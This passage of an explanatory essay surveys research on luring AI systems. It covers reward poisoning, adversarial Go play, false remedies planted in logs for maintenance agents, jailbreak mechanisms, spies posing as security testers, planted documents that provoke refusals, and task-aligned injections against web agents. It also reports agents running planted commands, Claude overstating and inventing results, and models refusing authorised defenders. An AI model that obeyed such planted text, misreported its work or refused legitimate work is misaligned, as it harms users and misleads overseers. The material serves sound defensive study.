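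With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going right from there is worth about 0.385. Walking into the wall is worth about 0.247, since it incurs a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. The attacker has to reverse this gap of about 0.139. Tampering by Δ at every step shifts an estimate by at most Δ / (1 − γ), or 10Δ, after discounting. The attacker can therefore raise one estimate by 10Δ and lower the other by 10Δ, which changes the gap by at most 20Δ. If Δ is below 0.139 / 20, or about 0.0069, the agent always ends up with the true ranking, whatever the attacker does. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack is always possible once Δ exceeds 0.132. The proofs don't establish whether attacks are possible between these two figures, but attacks with a Δ of 0.1 worked in their experiments.

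How long the attack takes depends on whether the attacker can watch the agent learn. A non-adaptive attacker fixes in advance how much to add to the reward for each move. He then has to wait for the agent to try every action in every state, which can take exponentially long in the number of states if the agent explores by occasional random moves. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's table as it changes. He uses rewards as bait for each step towards the state he cares about, then rewards the behaviour he wants there. If he is targeting several states, he starts with the farthest so that later training does not undo earlier training. Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid-like worlds this attack can work in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

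In the five-state row, a non-adaptive attack with a Δ of 0.2 took about 9,430 steps on average to impose the attacker's policy. An adaptive attack with a Δ of 1 took about 30, and an improved version took 13. The difference is partly due to the larger Δ, since adaptive attacks with a Δ of 0.1 did no better than non-adaptive ones. The polynomial result also assumes that the attacker can make large changes and cares about only a few states. The attacker must also be able to read the agent's table, which few outsiders could do. Changing the reward may be easier, because many systems take it from their users' clicks, purchases or mood. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who deliberately replies angrily when a chatbot compliments them.

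Reward poisoning passes the different-objective test more clearly than false observations do. Given the same tampered rewards, a learner built to minimize reward would learn to avoid the wall. If the attacked agent keeps learning after the tampering ends, the true rewards should eventually correct its behavior, but if learning stops first, it will keep walking into the wall even after the tampered rewards stop.

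### Opponents who keep to the rules

Most attackers cannot edit another system's camera feed or rewards. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker could achieve the same effect just by how it behaved in front of the victim. The experiments used zero-sum contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had trained by playing against themselves, which is supposed to prepare them for a wide range of opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents against these victims, which were no longer learning. The new opponents won reliably, although their movements looked random and uncoordinated.

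One explanation is that the victims' networks take in so many numbers that an odd enough posture confuses them. The attacks did work better when the networks had more inputs. But Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies remain vulnerable even when the state is only a few numbers and the victim observes all of them, so the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Whatever the explanation, movements that look random don't seem like bait, because they offer the victim nothing it has learned to pursue.

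Go is a better place to look for a lure, because a Go program computes its own chance of winning at every move. Players take turns placing stones to enclose territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained their adversaries in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could query its network but not inspect its weights.

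The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played straight from its network without searching ahead. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while enemy stones still stood in its territory, the adversary passed too, and the computer rules KataGo was using gave it no points for that territory. A rule against early passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole ring. This also works on KataGo without the patch:

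| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

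KataGo's estimates suggest that it mostly misjudges the position, although Wang and colleagues describe the adversary as luring it into letting the ring go. For most of a lost game, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the figure often collapses only one move before the capture. The agent in the bait example would take the bait again even if it knew everything, whereas KataGo's corrected estimate is that the position is lost. Searching further ahead also makes the attack less effective, as one would expect if the evaluation is at fault. Wang and colleagues found a likely location for the fault in the network. When they changed a single stone so that the ring was no longer a ring, a few channels in one layer responded very differently, while earlier layers showed no comparable change.

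A mistake can still be part of a lure, since the drone under the umbrella also acts on a wrong estimate. But that estimate draws the drone forward only because its objective is to maintain its distance. KataGo, by contrast, would presumably still overlook the danger to the ring and lose it if its objective were to win by as many points as possible, or to give a beginner a close game. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and a program with another objective might never build the ring. The adversary may therefore be luring KataGo into building the ring, but the capture itself looks like a simple mistake.

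### A false remedy in the logs

The closest thing to the bait example in a working system involves no reward. Some companies now use language-model agents to maintain their computer systems. When something breaks, the agent reads the logs and other data that the system records about itself (telemetry), decides on a cause, and proposes or carries out a fix.

Outsiders write some of that telemetry. When a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the website's server usually logs the failed request along with text the visitor supplied. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, used this to plant a false diagnosis. Their tool sends the site a burst of faulty requests, each carrying a short text that blames the errors on a plausible fault and recommends a remedy. The burst also triggers the alert that starts the agent. If the agent applies the remedy,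 it installs software from the attacker's source, reverts to a version with known security holes, or weakens a security setting. The attacker needs neither an account on the system nor knowledge of which agent or model it uses.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three simulated applications, with two agent designs, two models and the three kinds of harmful remedy, running each combination five times. The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in about 90% of the 180 trials, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are now old. Many of the failures had little to do with the agent's judgement. On the hotel-booking application, for instance, web addresses were the only outside text that reached the telemetry, and their encoding garbled the attacker's message. On the combination that had resisted best, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 trials when the agent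 ran on a schedule instead of in response to an alert.

An attack counts as a success here if the agent proposed the harmful remedy, which a person might still reject. But the agents tended to make the remedy more convincing. In one case, the agent added the exact version of the server software to the false diagnosis, a correct detail that an engineer could check and that the planted text had not mentioned.

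Pasquini and colleagues call the technique "adversarial reward-hacking". The name is an analogy, since the agent receives no reward while it works, but the arithmetic behind bait still applies fairly well. The agent's task is to find a cause and a fix. The planted text looks like a complete answer, and the agent can reach it in a few steps. A real investigation takes longer and would find nothing wrong except the attacker's requests. If the false answer looks as good as a true one, any tendency to finish sooner makes the agent more likely to accept it.

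The researchers also tried delivering a harmful remedy by ordinary prompt injection, placing it after one of ten stock openings, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. None of these attempts worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of them and ignored it in most of the rest. This supports the idea that the original attack succeeds by looking useful for the task. But the comparison covered only one application, one agent design and one model. Several of the openings were also written for chatbots and mentioned novels or role-playing games, so they would look strange in a server log whatever instruction followed. A fairer comparison would have used a plain instruction in the style of a log entry, with no diagnosis attached.

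The most direct use of the different-objective test would be to give the same logs to an agent with another task, such as counting the errors in each hour, which has no use for a remedy. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, came close to this. Shah planted commands in cloud logs and gave them to eight models under different instructions. One version told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. Another told it to report its findings and not carry out any fixes. Shah also ran the models on harmless logs, to see how often they issued dangerous commands with no attack at all. The harness intercepted every command before it could run. Five of the eight models show the range:

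| Model | Issued the planted command, free to fix | Issued the planted command, told only to report | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs, free to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sharp fall between the first two columns is the result expected if the attack works through the task of fixing things. But the second set of instructions also forbids the harmful act outright, so the fall may show only that most models obey a prohibition. Testing a task that gives the model no reason to run the command, but doesn't forbid it, would distinguish between the two explanations.

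The way a planted command was presented mattered here as well. GPT-4o resisted one marked as a system override in all five trials, but issued one that cited a made-up operating procedure in all five. This is only one pair of examples, but it agrees with what Pasquini and colleagues found. Devstral 2, a model from the French company Mistral, justified one planted command by saying that the logs documented the solution.

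Llama's 86.2% is harder to interpret because, as the last column shows, the model also issued dangerous commands on nearly half of the harmless logs. Some of those logs described old incidents and the steps that had resolved them, so Llama may run any command it finds in a log, with or without bait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but in 19.4% of the trials with planted text it issued some other dangerous command. It never did so on harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have affected its behavior.

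## Exploiting helpfulness and caution in language models

The maintenance agents that took a planted remedy from their logs were trying to fix a fault. Developers also train language models to refuse requests that could do harm, and an attacker can exploit either a model's helpfulness or its caution. The attacker can get the model to give a harmful answer by making that answer look useful or innocent enough, or to withhold a harmless one by making it look dangerous enough.

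### A simple rule for refusing

Suppose an assistant scores each request by

score = *h* − *w* · *p*

where *h* is how helpful an answer seems, *p* is the harm the assistant expects from answering (how likely the harm is, times how bad), and *w* is the weight that training has given to harm. The assistant answers if the score is above zero and otherwise refuses.

With *h* = 1, *p* = 0.3 and *w* = 5, the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the assistant refuses. An attacker can get an answer by making it seem twice as helpful (2 − 1.5 = 0.5) or by cutting the perceived harm to 0.1 (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). The real harm is the same in all three cases. An attacker can also cause a needless refusal. A harmless question with *h* = 1 and *p* = 0.02 scores 0.9, but raising its perceived harm to 0.3 lowers the score to −0.5.

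This rule is a simplification. No language model is known to store these three numbers, and the weight on harm seems to vary considerably by topic. Commercial systems also put separate filters around the model. But the rule helps to tell attacks apart, because different attacks change different terms in it.

### Competing objectives

People began trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT online when it was released. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) later proposed two explanations of why they worked.

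The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes safety conflict with the other two. One of Wei and colleagues' attacks asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, willing phrase. The model complies because the phrase is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. Another attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

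Both attacks lower the score of refusing, so they don't have to make the answer look more useful or less harmful. Under the rule above, a refusal scores zero, which is better than an answer that scores −0.5. If an attack lowers the refusal's score to −1, that answer becomes the better choice.

Wei and colleagues' second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more kinds of text in its early training than in its safety training. For example, it may learn to read an encoding but never be trained to refuse requests written in it. It then understands an encoded request and follows it, as if *p* were close to zero. The model lacks the disposition to refuse that kind of input, so the attacker is not setting one objective against another.

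Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now obsolete. They used 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from the developers' own safety tests.

| Attack | What it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | 0% |
| Willing opening phrase | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Plain greeting instead (control) | – | 6% | 0% |
| Style rules that exclude refusals | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
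| The same rules inverted (control) | – | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
| Most elaborate combination | Both | 94% | 81% |

The controls support the idea of competing objectives, more clearly for the style rules than for the opening phrase. On GPT-4, the opening phrase worked for seven requests and its control for two, while Claude resisted both. The style rules worked for eight requests on GPT-4 and five on Claude, and their control worked for none on either model. The strongest attacks combined methods that exploit competing objectives with methods that don't, so competing objectives cannot fully explain their success. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model.

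Claude v1.3 also resisted every attack based on role-play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. But it refused a harmless request presented in the same way, so it may have learned to refuse role-play prompts rather than harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. GPT-4 was open to attack because it could read the encoded requests, which the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand. They blamed competing objectives on the training formula, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its earlier version even while it is learning to be safe, so there is a trade-off at any size.

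### How much the account explains in 2026

Researchers still use the two categories. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use them to classify 19 earlier jailbreak detectors. They judge that 18 cover attacks that exploit competing objectives, but only 10 cover attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also starts from the two categories, and tests whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

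Some newer attacks fit both explanations. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, gave 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) harmful requests in either plain or technical language. The technical requests had an 11% higher success rate on average, with no jailbreak added. Shukla and colleagues suggest that jargon hides the intent while seeming to call for a helpful answer, which would both lower *p* and raise *h*.

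Later evidence on the claim about the training formula is mixed. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained small open models further on the same harmless data with six different formulas. Ordinary training made the models more capable but also easier to jailbreak. With a penalty for drifting from a reference model, their vulnerability to jailbreaks grew more slowly. Wei and colleagues had blamed a penalty of this kind, but here the reference model has presumably already had safety training, so staying close to it preserves the refusals. On school mathematics, however, averaged over all amounts of training, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary training and 11.5% with the penalty.

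The main change in the leading commercial systems is how much work a jailbreak takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. In February 2026, it introduced an automated attack that works on the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's testers had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

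FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The non-profit broke known jailbreaks into their parts, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for a method that worked across every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

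These tests measure the whole system, and the best-defended systems combine a trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs. A filter only has to label text as harmful or not, so it has no helpfulness to exploit. To get past it, an attacker has to make harmful text look harmless, which is closer to mismatched generalisation or deception. Competing objectives still explain why attacks succeed on a model with no filters, but they probably explain less about successful attacks on the strongest systems. This is uncertain because a search through thousands of prompts can find one that works without showing why it does.

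The institute's results also show that a system can be more cautious about some requests than others. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute, says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. In the rule's terms, *w* is much higher for the biological requests.

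### Spies who posed as testers

In a false-pretext attack, the user lies about who he is or what the answer is for. The lie lowers *p*, the assistant's estimate of the probability of harm, so even an assistant that weighs helpfulness and harm sensibly gives the wrong answer.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting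 to intrusion and which data to take.

The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. The lie was plausible because companies do pay outsiders to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and much of that work is technically the same as a real attack. The difference is the owner's permission, which Claude could not check from the conversation.

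The group also divided the operation into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which was given the whole plan. Each job looked legitimate by itself. If ten jobs each score +0.5, a rule that scores them one at a time will approve all ten, even though together they amount to a break-in. Anthropic does not separate the effect of the lie from that of dividing up the work, or report how many requests Claude refused. The case therefore shows that the combination can work, but not how often a lie would work alone.

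The operation resembles the case of the burglar who claims to be taking a locksmith's course, except that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse attacks like this one. The group's lie was useful only because Claude helps defenders and tries not to help attackers.

The group was detected because its activity went on for so long. Claude also accidentally hampered the operation. It often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

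Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since found the same method of running operations among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also gives a smaller example of a disguised purpose. A Russian-speaking operator running propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to score the station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political weighting, he relabeled the weighting neutrally and kept the scoring. Claude did refuse a request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources.

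### The cost to honest defenders

A developer could respond to false pretexts by making the model more suspicious of security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of suspicion harms defenders. They studied 2,390 single exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of the students' work, so every refusal was a mistake, at least from the students' point of view.

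The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained security vocabulary, such as terms for attack techniques or for the harmful part of malware, and 11.2% of those that did not. They most often refused requests for help securing a system against attack (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%), and refused none about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different now.

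The vocabulary matters less than the headline comparison suggests. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained the words in question, and that these account for only about 37 of the 291 refusals. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals, a classifier that used the general meaning of a request did well, while one that used only the security words and claims of permission did little better than chance. The models apparently refused requests that resembled harmful ones in content, as defenders' questions often do.

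Stating that they had permission didn't help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's defensive role or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The explanations may not have caused this difference, since people may be more likely to explain themselves when asking for something delicate. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of the fall might come from asking a second time. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests with both security words and a claim of permission, but by the same arithmetic that figure is based on about ten requests.

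If claiming permission does make models more likely to refuse, the likely reason is that attackers claim it too. A model trained on many false claims of permission would learn to treat such claims as a warning sign, and would then raise *p* even for people who are telling the truth. The espionage case is consistent with this. Its operators used elaborate personas and innocuous-looking jobs with a later model, and these are more convincing than one hurried sentence of explanation from a student under attack.

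Campbell and colleagues count evasive and unhelpfully vague answers as refusals, along with outright ones. That seems fair to someone whose network is under attack, but it makes their figures hard to compare with counts of outright refusals alone.

### Planting a reason to refuse

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants an answer from the assistant. An attacker may also exploit the assistant's caution to keep other people from getting answers.

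Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks the few documents closest to the user's question and passes them to the language model with the question. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, as they can on a wiki or a forum, they can influence what the model reads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* to make models refuse harmless questions.

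The TabooRAG attack writes one document for each question the attacker wants to block. The document stays close to the subject of the question but adds an invented risk, such as a legal restriction on disclosing the answer. It contains no instruction to refuse. If the model treats the document as true, answering appears harmful, and the model's own training leads it to refuse.

The attacker does not need access to the target. A language model drafts the document and tests it on a stand-in system that the attacker controls. The draft has to rank near the top of the search results and make the stand-in refuse. If it fails either test, the model tries again, using a record of failed attempts and a library of approaches that worked for similar questions. When a draft passes both tests, the attacker adds it to the real collection without trying it on the real system.

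Li and colleagues tried the attack on nine models, using 200 questions from each of three standard collections and leaving out any question that a model failed to answer without an attack. With a filter checking each new document for prompt injections, the attack blocked 62.1% of questions on average, ranging from 45.2% to 80.7% across models and collections. The best rival method in each case averaged 37.1%.

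The rival methods include some that give orders, which makes for a useful comparison. These are the results for GPT-5.2, with the share of questions blocked before and after the filter:

| Planted text | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to discuss something dangerous (MutedRAG) | 5.6% → 0% | 2.0% → 2.0% | 4.6% → 3.1% |
| Safety warning with an order to refuse (WDoS) | 25.0% → 0% | 8.5% → 1.3% | 87.7% → 0% |
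| Invented risk, no order (TabooRAG) | 76.3% → 73.1% | 68.5% → 67.8% | 94.5% → 76.0% |

The bare order rarely worked on GPT-5.2. The order inside a safety warning did much better where the search program found the document, and on HotpotQA it nearly matched TabooRAG. It did poorly on the other two collections largely because the search program returned the document for only 36% and 16% of the questions. The filter stopped this attack almost completely because it contains an order, but the invented risk got through because it contains none.

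The study counts an attack as successful if the model declines or reports that it cannot answer, without giving a substantive answer. This covers more than safety refusals, since a model might reply this way for a reason unrelated to harm, such as the planted document muddling the evidence. Li and colleagues partly address this by giving the model all the documents that contain the correct answer, and they report that the attack still largely works. A cleaner test would be to give the same documents to a copy of the model without its refusal training. If the copy answered, that would show that caution was responsible.

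In another of their tests, removing the invented details (dates, named files, particular events) cut the success rate against GPT-5.2 from 75.0% to 11.1%. A second filter, which checked new documents for plausibility, passed 96.3% of the full documents but only 14.8% of those without details. About three-quarters of the documents that passed the filter worked, with or without the details. The details therefore seem to have mattered much more for getting past the filter than for persuading GPT-5.2.

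A document that works on one model often works on others. Li and colleagues developed documents against Llama 3 8B, a small and fairly old model, and found that they blocked 83.3% of the Natural Questions set on GPT-5.2. They attribute this to developers training their models to refuse much the same things. These shared standards, though usually welcome in safety work, let an attacker develop a document on a free model and then use it against a commercial one.

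### Cars that stop for a picture or a cone

Driverless vehicles have a similar weakness, which is easier to see because they stop in the street. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected an image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla using its driver-assistance system braked for it. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which then stayed still until somebody removed the cones.

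The projected pedestrian corresponds to the invented risk, since it makes the car detect a danger that doesn't exist and respond as it should to a real one. The cone, however, is real. A person would see that a cone on the bonnet moves with the car and is no reason to stop for long, but the car stops as a fallback when it detects something it can't interpret. The attack works through an objective that the designers added for emergencies, as with the drone that lands when it loses its picture.

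Designers of self-driving vehicles choose stopping as the fallback because it is usually the safest response when the software cannot interpret a situation, but a stationary taxi can block an ambulance. Developers of language models may favor refusal for the same reason, and it can also cause harm. A defender in the middle of an intrusion may be worse off with no answer than with an imperfect one.

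A car's designers can add a distance sensor, which would find no solid object where the picture of the pedestrian is. A language model reading a false legal notice has no such independent check unless someone gives it a way to compare the notice with a source the attacker did not write.

### What one threshold can do

Under the rule, the model refuses a request with *h* = 1 whenever *p* is above 1/*w*. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 lowers this threshold from 0.2 to 0.1.

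Suppose an assistant assigns a perceived harm of 0.15 to three requests: one from a spy whose cover story lowered it from 0.3, one from a student defending a network, and a harmless question that a saboteur has made look risky by planting a document. The assistant answers all three at the lower weight and refuses all three at the higher one. Raising the weight stops the spy, but it also denies the student help and produces the refusal the saboteur wanted. No single threshold can separate the three requests, because they look equally harmful.

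A threshold still stops people who ask openly for something dangerous, and it forces others to spend time and money disguising their requests. It is most useful where the possible harm is very great and few honest people need the answer, as with some requests about biological weapons, so a stricter threshold makes sense there. It is much less useful in cybersecurity, because defenders need to ask many of the same questions as attackers.

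Better estimates of harm would help more than a different threshold. Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that tracks how a request's internal representation changes as it passes through the model's layers. On Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary requests and 2% of harmless requests containing alarming words. But no detector can distinguish a spy from a defender if both type the same thing, and a decision rule for that case has to start from how common spies and defenders are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

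The alternative is to use evidence from outside the request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic now does this on its most capable models. The company blocks some cyber requests outright, such as building ransomware. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it uses a programme that verifies defenders. The paper also explains why judging requests one by one is not enough. The espionage group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users among the 832 banned accounts in the study. The group differed in linking those techniques into one largely automatic operation, which is visible only in a record of the whole session.

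Verification protects honest defenders only while they control their own accounts. Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse describes attackers who ran their operations with access keys stolen from the company's customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Verifying the user also doesn't protect against a planted document, because the user in that case is honest. The system would have to check who wrote the document.

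## Harmful steps presented to web agents as part of the task

A web agent is a language model that controls a browser on its user's behalf. Like an assistant that looks up documents, it reads text that strangers wrote, but it can also act on that text, often with access to the user's accounts, files or card number.

### How a web agent works

In each round, the software around the model (the harness) collects the current page as text, a screenshot or both, and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model plans and picks an action, such as clicking the button marked "Continue". The harness carries out the action, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps.

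*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 open-source web agent projects. In 84% of them, fixed rules turn the model's chosen action into a browser command without further checking whether the action makes sense. In the paper's tests, harnesses built this way never stopped an attack at this last stage, when a harmful step is just a click or a filled-in field.

What an agent can give away depends on where it runs. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's browser has access to their logged-in accounts and saved passwords. One that opens a fresh browser on the user's computer starts without these but can usually read local files. An agent on a remote machine has none of these unless the user logs in or supplies the details.

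When a user writes "Register me for course A", the request doesn't mention a student number, a choice of session or a confirmation button. The agent learns about these from the form, and it could never finish if it did only what the user had spelled out. It also can't always check the page against another source. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs the identifier of the code repository that provides some function. The agent can check the identifier only against the repository itself, so treating the repository as untrusted would make the task impossible.

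An attacker who controls part of a form can add a step, and the agent has to rely partly on the attacker's text to judge whether the step belongs there.

### Task-aligned injection

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "task-aligned injection" for planted text that presents a harmful act as useful for the agent's task, for example as a suggestion, a notice from the site or a clarification of what the user wants. In a cruder prompt injection, the attacker tells the model to drop its task and do something else. The attacker in the paper only needs to be able to post a comment or buy an advertisement on a page that the agent will read.

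Researchers built a travel site, planted text in its comments and images, and gave agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. One comment claimed that joining a video meeting would lead to a better summary. Do Browser, an agent that runs as a browser extension, joined the meeting with the user's camera and microphone on. Its stated reason was to produce a better summary.

Shapira and colleagues describe nine types of harmful payload:

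- turning on the camera or microphone
- collecting private information
- stealing passwords
- stealing local files
- ending the task early
- trapping the agent in a loop
- acting in the user's name
- sending the agent to another site
- making it return false results

The researchers demonstrated attacks on four agents: Do Browser, Browser Use, OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator. Their headline success rate of 80–100% comes from further tests on Browser Use alone, with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran 20 trials for each combination of payload and model. Redirection and denial of service worked 90–100% of the time, and file theft and unauthorised social media posts worked 80–100% of the time. They sometimes reworded the more complex payloads before these trials, so the rates are for finished attacks, and an attacker's first attempt may succeed less often.

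The study does not show how much aligning the planted text with the task contributed, because it has no comparison in which the text contains a request for the same act without connecting it to the task. Shapira and colleagues noticed that Operator gave fewer warnings when the text was phrased as a recommendation than when it was phrased as an order, but they report no counts, and a recommendation can be just as irrelevant to the task as an order.

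A broadly worded request also makes more steps look like part of the task. Operator normally asked for confirmation before posting a comment, but when the user said he was going for coffee and wanted the job handled from start to finish, it posted an embarrassing comment under his name without asking.

### AgentBait

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how well the harmful act fit the task. They call the attack AgentBait and describe it as social engineering, meaning it works by deception or persuasion instead of a technical exploit. In each test, the user's prompt contains background information and a goal, and the web page contains a lure and a harmful act.

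They define two consistency variables. The first, α, is 0 if the lure conflicts with the background, as when the prompt gives a bank's real web address and the message comes from a misspelled one. It is 1 if nothing in the background contradicts the lure, even if the lure is false.

The second variable, γ, compares the harmful act with the goal:

- γ = −1 if they conflict, as when the user wants to read product reviews without giving personal data and the page asks for a home address
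- γ = 0 if the act seems consistent but goes too far, as when a site asks for a bank card number during a membership registration
- γ = +1 if the act is what the goal calls for, as when the user is applying for a job that requires personal details and the page asks for a national ID number

The same two comparisons underlie SUPERVISOR, the defence that Wu, Hong and colleagues propose.

The tests combine five kinds of lure with four kinds of harmful act: granting a permission, downloading a file, disclosing personal information, and disclosing more sensitive information. Each of the 20 pairs appears under five of the six combinations of α and γ and in five settings (shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email), for a total of 500 tasks. The tasks were run on five agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o. An attack succeeded if the agent's action log showed the harmful act, such as typing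 the test card number into the attacker's field.

The average success rate was 67.5%, from 62.6% on Skyvern to 72.0% on LiteWebAgent. It varied with the two variables as follows:

| Harmful act and user's goal | Lure contradicts the background (α = 0) | Lure contradicts nothing in it (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting (γ = −1) | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Seemingly consistent (γ = 0) | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Aligned (γ = +1) | 81.0% | Excluded |

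Contradicting the background facts in the agents' prompts lowered a lure's success rate by only two or three points, so the agents made little use of those facts. The fit between the act and the goal mattered much more. A closer fit raised the success rate on every framework, though by only three points for Agent-E when the lure didn't contradict the background.

The most effective lures were extra steps presented as part of the task (76.0%) and messages from a seemingly trusted source (75.8%), while urgency was the least effective (62.6%). Agents granted permissions most readily (80.9%) and gave up sensitive details such as card numbers least readily (56.4%). These breakdowns average nearly 70%, slightly above the overall 67.5%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison between card numbers and permissions. The model refused in 72% of the failed attacks. In the other failed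 attacks, the agent mostly got stuck or clicked the wrong thing.

These pages were simplified. Wu, Hong and colleagues also cloned pages from 26 real websites and added pop-ups to make 104 test pages. The success rate fell by 12.4%, which they attribute to agents struggling with complicated pages. Among attempts that ended in either success or refusal, the rate stayed above 70%.

### Fit or permission?

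The main AgentBait experiment comes close to the different-objective test, because the page can stay the same while the user's request changes. But the requests differ in what the user allows as well as in what the task needs. All four published examples of a conflicting goal contain a restriction, such as searching for travel tips with downloads prohibited. A sample prompt asks the agent to buy a computer and forbids disclosing sensitive information. The aligned examples amount to permission, because the user asks for the file or says that the job application requires personal details.

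So some of the rise from 53% to 81% may have happened only because agents are more likely to do what their users allow. Shah's tests of maintenance agents had the same problem. A cleaner version of the AgentBait test would give the agent a task that asks it to read reviews and doesn't mention personal data.

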